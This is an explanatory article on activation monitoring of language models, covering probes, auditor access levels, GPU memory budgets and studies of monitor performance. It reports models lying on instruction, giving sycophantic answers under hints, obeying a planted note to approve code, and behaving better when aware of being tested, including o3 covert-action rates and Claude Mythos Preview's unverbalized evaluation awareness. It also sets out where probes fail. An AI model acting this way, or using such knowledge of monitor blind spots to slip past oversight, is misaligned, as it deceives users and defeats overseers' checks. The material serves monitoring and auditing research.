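# Activation monitoring on consumer GPUs and on frontier models: hardware, access and limits

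## What activation monitoring reads and what access it needs

Activation monitoring is the practice of reading the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text, and using them to judge what the model is doing. A developer might use it to check whether a user is working towards a weapon, or whether the model's answer is a lie. A person or a second model could also check for these by reading the conversation, but activation monitoring uses the model's intermediate results, called activations. Each activation is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

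Running a simple monitor takes little computation, but getting access to the activations is usually harder. Someone with a gaming PC can read every activation of a small open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters (the learned numbers, or weights) anyone may download. Outsiders need the company's permission to read the activations of OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models.

### One token through a transformer

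Most large language models are transformers. If the prompt is "The ship left" and each word is one token, the model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The embedding for "left" is the same here as in "turn left", so it contains no information about the ship yet.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 of them, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, note. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token separately). Neither part replaces the vector r. Each computes an update and adds it:

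r′ = r + attention(r and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next r = r′ + MLP(r′)

The running vector r is the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. The two lines leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before each part uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar simplification to emphasise the additive structure, in which many components write into one shared vector. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the vector until a later layer actively deletes it. A monitor reading a middle layer can therefore find traces of work done many layers earlier. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

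Tokens affect one another only through attention. From the residual stream of each token, an attention head (one of several that run in parallel in each layer) computes three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "left" by the keys for "The", "ship" and "left", and converts the three results into proportions that sum to one. If "ship" receives 0.8, most of what the head adds to the stream of "left" comes from the value for "ship". The vector for "left" now contains information about a ship departing.

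After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as y = Softmax(LN(h_L)·W_U), where h_L is the residual stream after the last layer, LN the normalisation and W_U the unembedding. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

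A monitor can read activations at any point along this path. It usually reads the residual stream after a middle or late layer, but it can also read the output of a single attention head or the activations inside an MLP. The logit lens, a crude method that needs no training, applies the model's final step (unembedding and softmax) to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

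In these models, attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so the vectors for "ship" stay the same whatever text comes after. Inference software processes all the prompt's tokens together during prefill, then produces new tokens one at a time during decode. Because earlier vectors don't change, each decode pass computes vectors only for the newest token and reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens. The software keeps these in memory in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text.

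Prefill produces activations for the entire prompt before the model writes anything, and decode produces one more activation per layer for each new token. The KV cache can't replace these activations because it stores keys and values, not the residual stream. The software normally discards the residual stream as soon as the next layer has used it. A monitor must copy it before then, or someone must run the finished transcript through the model again, which is called replay.

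### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains on activations to predict a property of the text or of the model's behaviour. The most common sort is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single learned number. The expression w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps the result z to a number between 0 and 1.

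Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training on labelled examples of medical and non-medical questions produced w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and b = −0.5. A new question gives the activation h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The products are 3.0, −0.5 and −1.0, which sum to 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. Another question gives h = (0.2, 1.0, 1.0). The products sum to −1.2, adding b gives −1.7, and the score is about 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels the first question medical and the second non-medical. A probe that flags particular interactions in this way is an activation monitor. The procedure is the same for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, and the entire probe consists of 4,097 numbers.

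The individual entries of an activation vector have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The information lies in directions, such as w. For the same reason, a probe trained on one model's activations generally gives nonsense on another's, even when the two models' vectors have the same number of entries.

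A successful probe shows that an activation vector contains certain information, but leaves open whether the model used it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three open-weight vision-language models pictures of coloured shapes and asked questions that called for a one-word reply, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the sphere's material and size. They also recovered the colours and number of the background objects, which no question had mentioned and which the models hardly needed to answer. Accuracy was close to the ceiling for nearly all of these attributes. Similarly, a high score from a monitor for weapons requests may reflect only a topic that occurs in the prompt, not what the model is going to do.

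### Why a text interface cannot supply activations

To copy an activation, a programmer attaches a hook, a piece of code tied to a chosen point in the model. When the computation reaches that point, the software runs the hook, which can save the vector or change it before the next layer receives it. The programmer has to attach the hook before the run begins, inside the program that does the matrix multiplications, so whoever controls that program decides whether to allow hooks. A customer who sends a prompt over the internet controls only the prompt and some settings, and so can't attach one.

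OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, lists what a customer gets back: the text or tool calls, the reason generation stopped, token counts and, on request, log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. The response has no field for activations. In the page's example reply to "Hello!", the model gave "Hello" a log probability of −0.317 as the first token and "Hi" one of −1.319, or about 73% and 27%. All the other tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining probability, which is less than half a per cent.

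These figures come from the end of the model's computation, and nobody can simply work backwards from them to the activations. Even a customer who knew the unembedding matrix would have at most 20 constraints per position on a vector of several thousand numbers, and in a closed model (one whose parameters stay with the developer) the matrix is also secret. Recovering activations from earlier layers would mean reversing further steps that the customer cannot see.

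Token probabilities are still useful, because a classifier trained on them can pick up information that the text leaves out. Fedzechkina and colleagues also trained probes on the highest logits alone. These revealed about as much about the object in the question as equally small projections from inside the model, though less about the background. Such a classifier is not an activation monitor, however, and access to token probabilities is unreliable. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that some commercial interfaces return none. OpenAI warns that parameter support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In a company forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report errors when they request log probabilities from several GPT-5 series models, but these reports are anecdotal and the faults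 may be temporary.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

People who audit AI systems sort access into three levels but define them slightly differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and study outputs. In that paper, white-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients (which measure how a small change inside the model would change its output) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to token probabilities or some inner activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classes a limited view of activations as grey-box. Fedzechkina and colleagues instead use grey-box for output logits and white-box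 for the internals.

The narrower usage is more practical for activation monitoring because it separates grey-box from white-box access at the point where a probe on activations becomes possible. In this usage, black-box access means outputs only, grey-box access adds signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds internals such as activations and gradients. Because usage differs, an evaluator described in an audit report as having "grey-box access" may or may not have seen any activations.

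White-box access also comes in degrees. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes levels of access that start with the reply, then move to the token probabilities, the last hidden layer, and so on inward to the first. It also defines a probe more broadly, as any model that maps whatever the auditor can obtain to an estimate of the property in question. By that definition, a black-box auditor can train a probe on text alone.

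### Memory, money or permission

What stands in the way of a would-be monitor depends on the model.

Memory is the main constraint when monitoring a small open-weight model on one's own GPU, since the licence already gives permission and the card is already paid for. The card's memory, or VRAM, must hold the weights, the KV cache and the working data of each layer. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model alone take about 16 GB. Monitoring adds little to this, because a copy of one 4,096-number activation at two bytes per number takes 8 KB, and the probe is also small.

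For an open-weight model too large for that card, the main obstacle is cost. The practitioner still has the right to run the model and attach hooks anywhere, but needs to rent or buy several data-centre GPUs, or use a remote service that runs hooks for its users. An ordinary hosted version does not allow hooks. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) includes a survey of interfaces that return token probabilities. One is a Cloudflare service for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it returns up to 20 candidate tokens per position. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so customers of that service have grey-box access to a model that anyone with enough hardware could inspect in full.

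Outsiders need the developer's permission to monitor a closed model's activations, no matter how many GPUs they have. Goyal and colleagues attribute companies' reluctance to grant access to trade secrets and privacy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public products and public information, and that deeper access typically comes through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer's own engineers run the model, so for them monitoring its activations is a matter of engineering and cost. An outsider can still replay a closed model's transcripts through an open-weight proxy model, but this produces the proxy's activations rather than the closed model's.

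### Holding the weights and receiving activations

White-box work can be done without the weights. Training a linear probe requires activations and labels, and scoring each text then requires one activation from the same layer. Someone else can compute all of these and send them.

The recipient is still worse off than someone who holds the weights. Someone with the weights can try another layer if the first gives poor results, run new texts, change an activation to see whether the output changes, and repeat all this a year later. The recipient has vectors only for the texts and layers that the other party agreed to run, and must ask for anything more. The recipient also can't verify from the vectors alone that they came from the model the public uses, or from the transcript in question.

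Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement between the two, which they call de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run arbitrary analyses on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. They give OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-3.5 as an existing example that works a little like this, since it let customers change parameters they never saw. They also discuss a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and submit the code for the developer to run on the real model. Auditors could submit hook code the same way and receive only the activations or the probe's scores.

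Sharing a model's internals carries some risk even when the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse engineer a model, and might even allow some of its parameters to be recovered. Casper and colleagues accept that sharing certain quantities could allow such reconstruction, but suggest that sharing a small subset of the weights might be fairly harmless. They consider designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure an open research problem.

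## Deciding whether the task needs the model's own activations

It is worth checking whether activations detect the property in question better than text and token probabilities do before paying for GPUs or asking a developer for access. If they do, the source of the activations also matters. A monitor might need activations from the model's original run, or a replay through the same model or even a cheaper proxy might be enough.

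Two papers from 2026 provide partial evidence on whether a task needs the model's own activations. Goyal and colleagues compared probes with different levels of access to the same models. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) gave every monitor full access and varied the conversation that produced the activations.

### What extra access adds on three audit tasks

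Goyal and colleagues compare access with two other things an auditor might ask for, data and computing power. Their procedure starts with a property ψ that the auditor wants to know, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a score for how well the auditor estimates it. A researcher trains a probe (which in this paper can be a classifier of text alone) to estimate ψ, and repeats this for every combination in a grid of access levels, query counts and probe sizes. For each combination r, P(r) is the best score that any probe design reached.

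Combinations of access and queries with equal P(r) form level curves. If one curve passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't raise P(r). A researcher needs complete access to draw these curves, so the method can inform later audits but can't replace them. P(r) is also only a lower bound, because someone may design a better probe for the same resources.

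The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect is expected, because anyone with enough of the classifier's outputs can calculate the gap.

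In the second task, a dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to be close to the real one but to give the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that received only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, however many queries they had. The raw output score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. An auditor can't tell from a bare prediction which input produced it, but the first hidden layer is close enough to the input to make a mismatch detectable.

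These two tasks use tiny networks with three hidden layers, so their numbers don't carry over to language models. The results are still a reason to check first whether the outputs already determine the answer.

### Lie detection in four language models

The third task is much closer to activation monitoring. Goyal and colleagues took transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies by open-weight models. A user asks whether a statement is true or false, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and judges the same statement correctly under neutral prompts.

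The four models were Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the figures give billions of parameters), with roughly 5,000 transcripts each. The researchers replayed every transcript through the model that had written it and trained probes at increasing levels of access:

- At the lowest level, the probe received the question and the reply as token counts, compressed to 128 numbers each, plus their lengths.
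- The next level added eight summary figures about token probabilities, such as the average log probability of the reply's tokens.
- The remaining levels added the residual stream at 97% of the model's depth, then at 95, 90, 80, 60 and 20%. Each was an average over the reply's tokens, compressed to 256 numbers.

The table gives average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts | Range across models, 3,000 transcripts |
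|---|---|---|---|
| Text as token counts | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Plus five further layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |

Averaged over all data amounts, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Even with 3,000 transcripts, probes with no hidden layers reached only 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The advantage of that layer shrank from about 0.20 with 100 transcripts to 0.08 with 3,000.

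Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier, did as well as the best of the larger networks in almost every case. So someone who gets one layer's activations doesn't need an elaborate classifier to use them.

Mistral behaved differently from the other three models, so an access rule based on tests of Qwen would have been wrong for it. With 3,000 transcripts, token probabilities helped Mistral more than the first hidden layer did (0.086 against 0.078), and deeper layers brought further gains.

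Each probe kept everything from the levels before it, so the small gains from later layers measure only what a middle layer adds to a late one. The experiment did not test the layers separately, and a middle layer alone might have done just as well.

A more serious problem is that the text baseline is weak. Token counts can show that a reply contains "false" and "Bishkek", but not whether Bishkek is a city. In this dataset a lie is nearly always a wrong answer to a simple factual question, so a language model that knew the facts could probably label most replies from the text alone. The hidden layers also had an advantage over the text features because the replay included the system prompt. The probe never received that prompt as text, but the reply's activations could carry traces of the order to deceive. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly have picked up this instruction,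 which an auditor with the whole transcript could read directly.

The 0.13 is therefore a gain over a crude reader. This experiment doesn't show how activations would compare with a strong language model that reads the entire transcript, including the system prompt.

### Lies of a kind the probe has not met

A monitor usually has to work on cases unlike its training data. Goyal and colleagues tested the probes trained on ordered lies, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie from the same dataset. In the first, the user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In the second, the model picks a multiple-choice answer different from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it usually claims to be.

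With all the hidden layers and the maximum data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. For these lies, the probe performed best with only text and token probabilities, and its performance declined modestly as hidden layers were added.

More training data made performance on new lies worse on average. At full access, AUROC on new lies was 0.695 with 100 transcripts, 0.701 with 300 and 0.668 with 3,000, while performance on the familiar lies kept rising. Averaged over the hidden layers, more data helped in four of the eleven combinations of model and test set and hurt in seven. The researchers suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the extra data fits the probe more tightly to one kind of lie. Probes without hidden layers showed no such decline.

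This matters a great deal when deciding whether to ask for access. In all three new test sets, the transcript alone doesn't settle whether the model lied, because the label depends on what the model says under neutral conditions. A text monitor has the least evidence in these cases and the model's internals should be most useful, yet the probes did badly. A probe trained directly on such lies might do better. But an auditor who reports an AUROC of 0.99 on one kind of lie has so far shown very little about how well the probe detects other kinds.

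### Whether the original run matters

If a probe beats the text baseline, the next step is to check whether it depends on the exact computation that produced the behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues studied this with two tasks in which something in the context pushes a model towards a particular answer.

In the sycophancy task, the model reads an anecdote from an online forum and says whether its author was in the wrong. The user adds a hint in favour of one answer. The dataset contains only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers labelled each case by running the same prompt without the hint. The second task has the same structure, but the model reviews a proposed code change and the hint is a planted note telling it to accept. In both tasks, the model answers with a single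 token and writes no reasoning, so the monitor has no chain of thought to read.

The monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each consisted of small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, attached to the model and switched on only after the conversation had ended. The adapted model then answered yes or no to a follow-up question about whether the answer would have changed, while attending to the stored keys and values of the whole conversation. Such a monitor can use information from every layer and token, so a bad choice of layer is unlikely to explain a poor result.

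One monitor learned from the original conversations. The others learned from altered versions, but had to predict what had happened in the original:

- In the paraphrased version, another model had reworded the input. In the code task, the tool's output also came in a different format.
- In the serialized version, the text stayed word for word the same, but the entire conversation sat inside one user message, with tags to show who had said what.
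- In the system-prompted version, both the text and the turns stayed the same, and an added system prompt told the model that it was looking at a replay.

For four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, monitors trained on the original conversations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on sycophancy. Monitors trained on the serialized and system-prompted versions reached 0.95 to 0.97, and those trained on the paraphrased version reached 0.87 to 0.91. Across both tasks, the original version beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. It was ahead on average in every setting, though the confidence interval for the difference included zero for one Gemma model on sycophancy. With a fixed threshold, the original beat the best altered version by up to 0.04 in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

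On sycophancy, changing the wording caused a far larger loss than changing the format around it. On the code task, the paraphrased version lost more than the serialized one for one model (0.058 against 0.036) but less for the other (0.022 against 0.053). Anyone who plans to analyse conversations later should store them verbatim and with their formatting, since changing the wording or the formatting can lose part of what a monitor could gain from the original.

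Token probabilities also did well on sycophancy. Oldfield and colleagues scored each case by how much more probable the hinted answer was than the alternative, reasoning that a narrow preference suggests the hint changed the answer. This method needs no training or activations, and it scored 0.92 to 0.96. On the code task, its results varied widely between models. It scored 0.56 for one, close to guessing, and 0.82 for another, where the activation monitor scored 0.80, a difference too small to be conclusive.

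### Where the original computation helps most

In roughly one in six or seven test cases on the sycophancy task, paraphrasing the anecdote changed the correct label, because the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording. Every monitor did worse on these cases than on average. The one trained on original conversations still came first for all four models, often by a wider margin than in the average results. The score based on token probabilities had an AUROC up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest.

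The comparison is not a fair one for the paraphrased monitor, because these cases were selected for having a different label in its version of the conversation. The serialized and system-prompted monitors give a fairer comparison, because their text was identical to the original. Cases where a small change in wording is enough to change what the model does may also be the ones an auditor cares about.

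In a further experiment with one 14-billion-parameter model, the monitor saw only the conversation without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. Training on the original conversations again gave the best results.

Even the monitors with "original" access learned from a replay. Oldfield and colleagues fed the exact recorded tokens back through the same model and got nearly the same performance as with activations saved during the live run. Someone who holds the weights can therefore decide to examine a conversation after it ends, as long as the record includes the system prompt, tool outputs and formatting.

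A replay can also go wrong without any error message, for example if the software marks the turns of the conversation in the wrong format. Goyal and colleagues checked for this by comparing the log probability of the recorded reply under the correct format and under a deliberately wrong one. The correct format raised it by 3.26 per token for Gemma but by only 0.15 for Mistral, so the check could miss a mistake with Mistral.

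Oldfield and colleagues also trained a separate monitor for each version of the conversations, so they did not test a monitor trained on the originals against altered transcripts. That mismatch is a likely mistake in practice and could cause a drop far larger than 0.014. Their tasks also had only two possible answers and no written reasoning, which makes them very different from the work of an agent that runs for hours.

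### Reading a closed model's transcripts with a proxy

These controls ran every altered transcript through the model that had produced the behaviour, so none of them tests a proxy model. An outsider therefore can't use the small loss from reformatting a conversation to predict the results of reading a closed model's transcripts with a small open-weight model.

A proxy computes its activations from the transcript alone, so they can't contain any information about the closed model's run that isn't in the transcript. A probe on a proxy is therefore a text classifier built on a pretrained language model. That may be enough for the task. For example, the evidence needed to flag conversations about building a weapon is in the text, and a proxy's activations may represent it much better than token counts do. But if the aim is to learn whether the closed model internally treated a conversation as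 a test, a probe on a proxy can only detect whether the conversation looks like one.

Published evidence on proxies is limited and mostly comes from related tasks. Oldfield and colleagues review several studies that compare a model's own activations with another model or with plain text. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on the model's own activations and probes on another model's can perform differently on questions that only one of the models answers correctly. When both models succeed and fail on the same questions, a proxy can score very well without detecting anything specific to the monitored model.

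Other results are mixed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that some models learn to explain their own activations better than other models can. But Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from access to activations when predicting how a change to the prompt would affect the answer. These experiments differ too much from monitoring a frontier model with a small proxy to support an estimate of how much performance would be lost.

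A practitioner can get a better estimate by rehearsing with two open-weight models, using the larger one to stand in for the closed model and produce the transcripts. The practitioner then trains one probe on the larger model's activations and another on the smaller model's activations, using the same text and labels for both. Conversations on which the two models would behave differently are worth scoring separately. The result still calls for caution, because a small proxy may differ more from a closed frontier model than the two rehearsal models differ from each other.

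### The case for looking inside

Before these measurements, Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that white-box access to a model's internals lets auditors attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Only part of this argument concerns reading activations. For example, an auditor searching for inputs that break a model's safeguards needs gradients more than a probe.

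Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to the ordinary interface did not. This is good evidence that deep access helps in general, but weaker evidence that activations help, because the successful team also had the training data.

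A more specific argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could behave well in every test and differently after release. An evaluator with access to the model's reasoning can find this awareness in the text only if the model mentions it. On this view, evaluators should assume that awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. Apollo Research has a stake in better access because it evaluates frontier models for their developers, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

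The post reports an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model in which researchers edited the model's reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. This is direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The experiment required permission to edit the reasoning and did not involve activations.

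The evidence for using activations comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model. Apollo Research reports 6.5% "unverbalized" awareness and 0.8% "verbalized" awareness. These figures are correct but need explanation.

### What the Claude Mythos Preview figures measure

Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, describes automated audits in which another AI system puts the model through invented scenarios. Anthropic removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the remaining turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and some form of awareness in 7.6%. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that transcribes the card's chart, the 7.6% was made up of 6.5% with internal signs only, 0.8% with written signs only and 0.3% with both. The internal method therefore missed most of the 1.1%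 of turns in which the model expressed awareness in writing.

Anthropic got the 6.5% figure using an activation verbalizer, not a linear probe. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short description in ordinary language. Anthropic applied it just before each reply, and a grader judged whether the description mentioned an evaluation. In one scenario, a credit union's assistant noticed signs that a customer might be suicidal and offered crisis contacts. In its written reasoning, the assistant treated the customer as a real person in distress, but the verbalizer described the exchange as an AI safety test.

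The error rate of the 6.5% figure is unknown because nobody has an independent record of what the model took the situation to be. Oldfield and colleagues note in their review that verbalizers can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic built a simpler detector from the difference between activations on prompts with and without test language, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. The company had more confidence in the cases where the two methods clearly agreed.

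In a control set of 465 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, the verbalizer method flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. If the method flagged conversations at random, the rate should have been similar to the rate in the audits. But the audits were full of dramatic situations, unlike ordinary coding sessions, and Anthropic accepts that the false alarm rate could be higher in high-stakes real use.

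To see whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic weakened the related directions in the activations of an earlier version of the model and repeated the audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The increase was mostly in cooperation with human misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The overall rate was still lower than that of the company's two previous models without any such intervention. Tests of the unmodified model therefore seem to have made it look somewhat better than it was.

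Later system cards leave the issue open. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well, but mentions some worrying hints about evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says evaluation awareness occurs at significant rates and is not always verbalized.

Evaluation awareness is the clearest case for using a model's own activations, because it concerns how that particular model treats a situation, and the model may not mention it in its text. A proxy model's activations can't show this. Altering the prompt for a replay could interfere with it, because a system prompt that announces a replay tells the model that the situation is not live. Apollo Research asks developers to give external evaluators intermediate activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness, along with a way to weaken the related directions. Weakening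 those directions goes beyond monitoring, because evaluators must be able to change activations as well as read them.

### An order of work

The evidence supports starting with the cheapest source of information and stopping as soon as it is good enough.

The first step is to write down the property to be monitored and ask whether a careful person with the complete transcript could label it. If a bank wants to catch an assistant that quotes the wrong fees, a reader with the price list can do so, and the bank probably doesn't need activations. If the property is that the model is aware of something it doesn't say, or falsely denies knowing something, the transcript may not be enough to label it, and the case for using activations is stronger.

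The next step is a strong text baseline, in which a capable language model should read the full conversation, including the system prompt and any tool outputs, with access to the facts it needs. A small classifier trained on the text is a useful second baseline. Comparing activations only with token counts would exaggerate the value of the activations, as the Bishkek example suggests.

Token probabilities are the next thing to try, if the interface returns them. When the model chooses between a few fixed answers, the difference between their log probabilities may be enough. Longer replies can be summarised using the average, minimum and spread of the log probabilities, and the model's uncertainty at each token.

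The practitioner should try one layer only after that. With an open-weight model, they can replay the transcripts and train a linear probe, as a later section explains. Someone without access to a closed model's activations can practice on open-weight models first, then ask the developer for one layer's activations on a limited set of transcripts. They should choose that layer's position based on those trials, because the lie-detection results don't show that the last layer is best.

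Each step needs testing on unseen data, and holding out a random tenth of the transcripts is not enough. Versions of the same question must stay on the same side of the split, or the probe can succeed by memorizing the question. At least one test set should contain a different kind of case, such as another type of lie, another prompting method or another model. The comparison should also be repeated with new splits. In the lie-detection study, redrawing the data typically changed AUROC by about 0.007, so a gain of 0.01 from a single split is weak grounds for a difficult negotiation over access to activations.

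If a monitor that uses one layer's activations also outperforms monitors that use the text and token probabilities on new kinds of cases, there is good reason to ask for more layers, more transcripts or the ability to run new tests. If it does better only on familiar data, more varied training examples will probably help more than deeper access to the model.

Some properties, such as unverbalized evaluation awareness, have no reliable labels, so an evaluator cannot calculate an AUROC for them and needs other checks. The evaluator can build pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test, check that the monitor separates pairs it has not seen, and measure how often it fires in ordinary use. The evaluator can also weaken the direction that the monitor reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does when random directions are weakened. For a closed model,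 these checks require the developer's cooperation, and the request is easier to justify if the evaluator has already run them on an open-weight model.

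## Fitting the model into the memory of a consumer GPU

To monitor an open-weight model on a gaming PC, the practitioner has to fit the model, the text and the monitor onto the graphics card together. The memory they need is a sum of five terms:

memory = weights + KV cache + working memory + saved activations + monitor

The weights usually take up most of it, but long texts and careless saving can need as much again.

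### The budget for Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 8.03 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width (the length of its residual stream vectors) of 4,096. The table gives each term for one text of 8,192 tokens, at two bytes (16 bits) per number.

| Term | Formula, in bytes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 | 16.1 GB |
| KV cache | tokens × layers × 2 × KV heads × head width × 2 | 1.1 GB |
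| Working memory | tokens in the pass × about 3 × MLP width × 2 | 0.7 GB |
| Saved activations | tokens × saved layers × width × 2 | 0.07 GB per layer |
| Monitor (linear probe) | (width + 1) × 2 | 8 KB |

The total is about 17.9 GB. A card sold as 16 GB holds 17.2 billion bytes, because memory makers count in powers of two, so it can hold the weights alone but not the weights and this text together. With 2,048 tokens the total is 16.5 GB, which fits only if little else is using the card, since the driver and the desktop also take several hundred megabytes.

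For each token, Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache stores one key and one value for each of eight heads in each of 32 layers. Each key or value has 128 numbers, which makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, or 128 KiB at two bytes each. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 17.2 GB, more than the weights. It also grows with the number of texts in a batch. A replay that handles each transcript in a single pass needs almost no cache if the practitioner turns caching off, because the software can then discard a layer's keys and values as soon as that layer has finished.

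Working memory holds the intermediate results of whichever layer is running. The largest are in the MLP, which expands each token's vector to 14,336 numbers and needs about three arrays of that size at once. The next layer reuses the space, so a model with more layers doesn't need more working memory.

The logits at the end can be much larger. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how quantized models drift from their originals, lists a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 151,000 for Qwen3-8B. Logits for all 8,192 positions in the Llama example would take 2.1 GB, or twice that if the software converts them to 32 bits. A monitor that reads a hidden layer doesn't use logits, so a replay can skip them, and generation requires them only for the last position.

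Saving one layer's activations takes 8 KiB per token, so saving all 32 layers takes twice as much memory as the KV cache. In *Extract activations for interpretability*, a software guide from the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard, one layer's activations for 16 texts of 4,096 tokens each take about 1 GB at four bytes per number. The guide lists a total of 256 GB for 32 layers and some 2,000 texts, but multiplying its figures gives over 4 TB.

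The institute's software copies activations to system RAM after each layer, which saves GPU memory but can fill the RAM. The institute advises users to save activations from no more than three to five layers for a few thousand texts, store them at 16 bits and keep only the tokens they need. Saving activations for only the last token of 2,000 texts takes 16 MB per layer.

### Probes are tiny, sparse autoencoders are not

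*NeuroFilter* (2026) describes probes that detect attempts to extract private information from AI agents. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 7 KiB, while a competing defence built from additional language models needed more than 60 GB.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is much larger than a probe. It is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. For an activation h, it computes

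features f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

reconstruction ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With width d and m features, each of the two matrices has d × m entries, so

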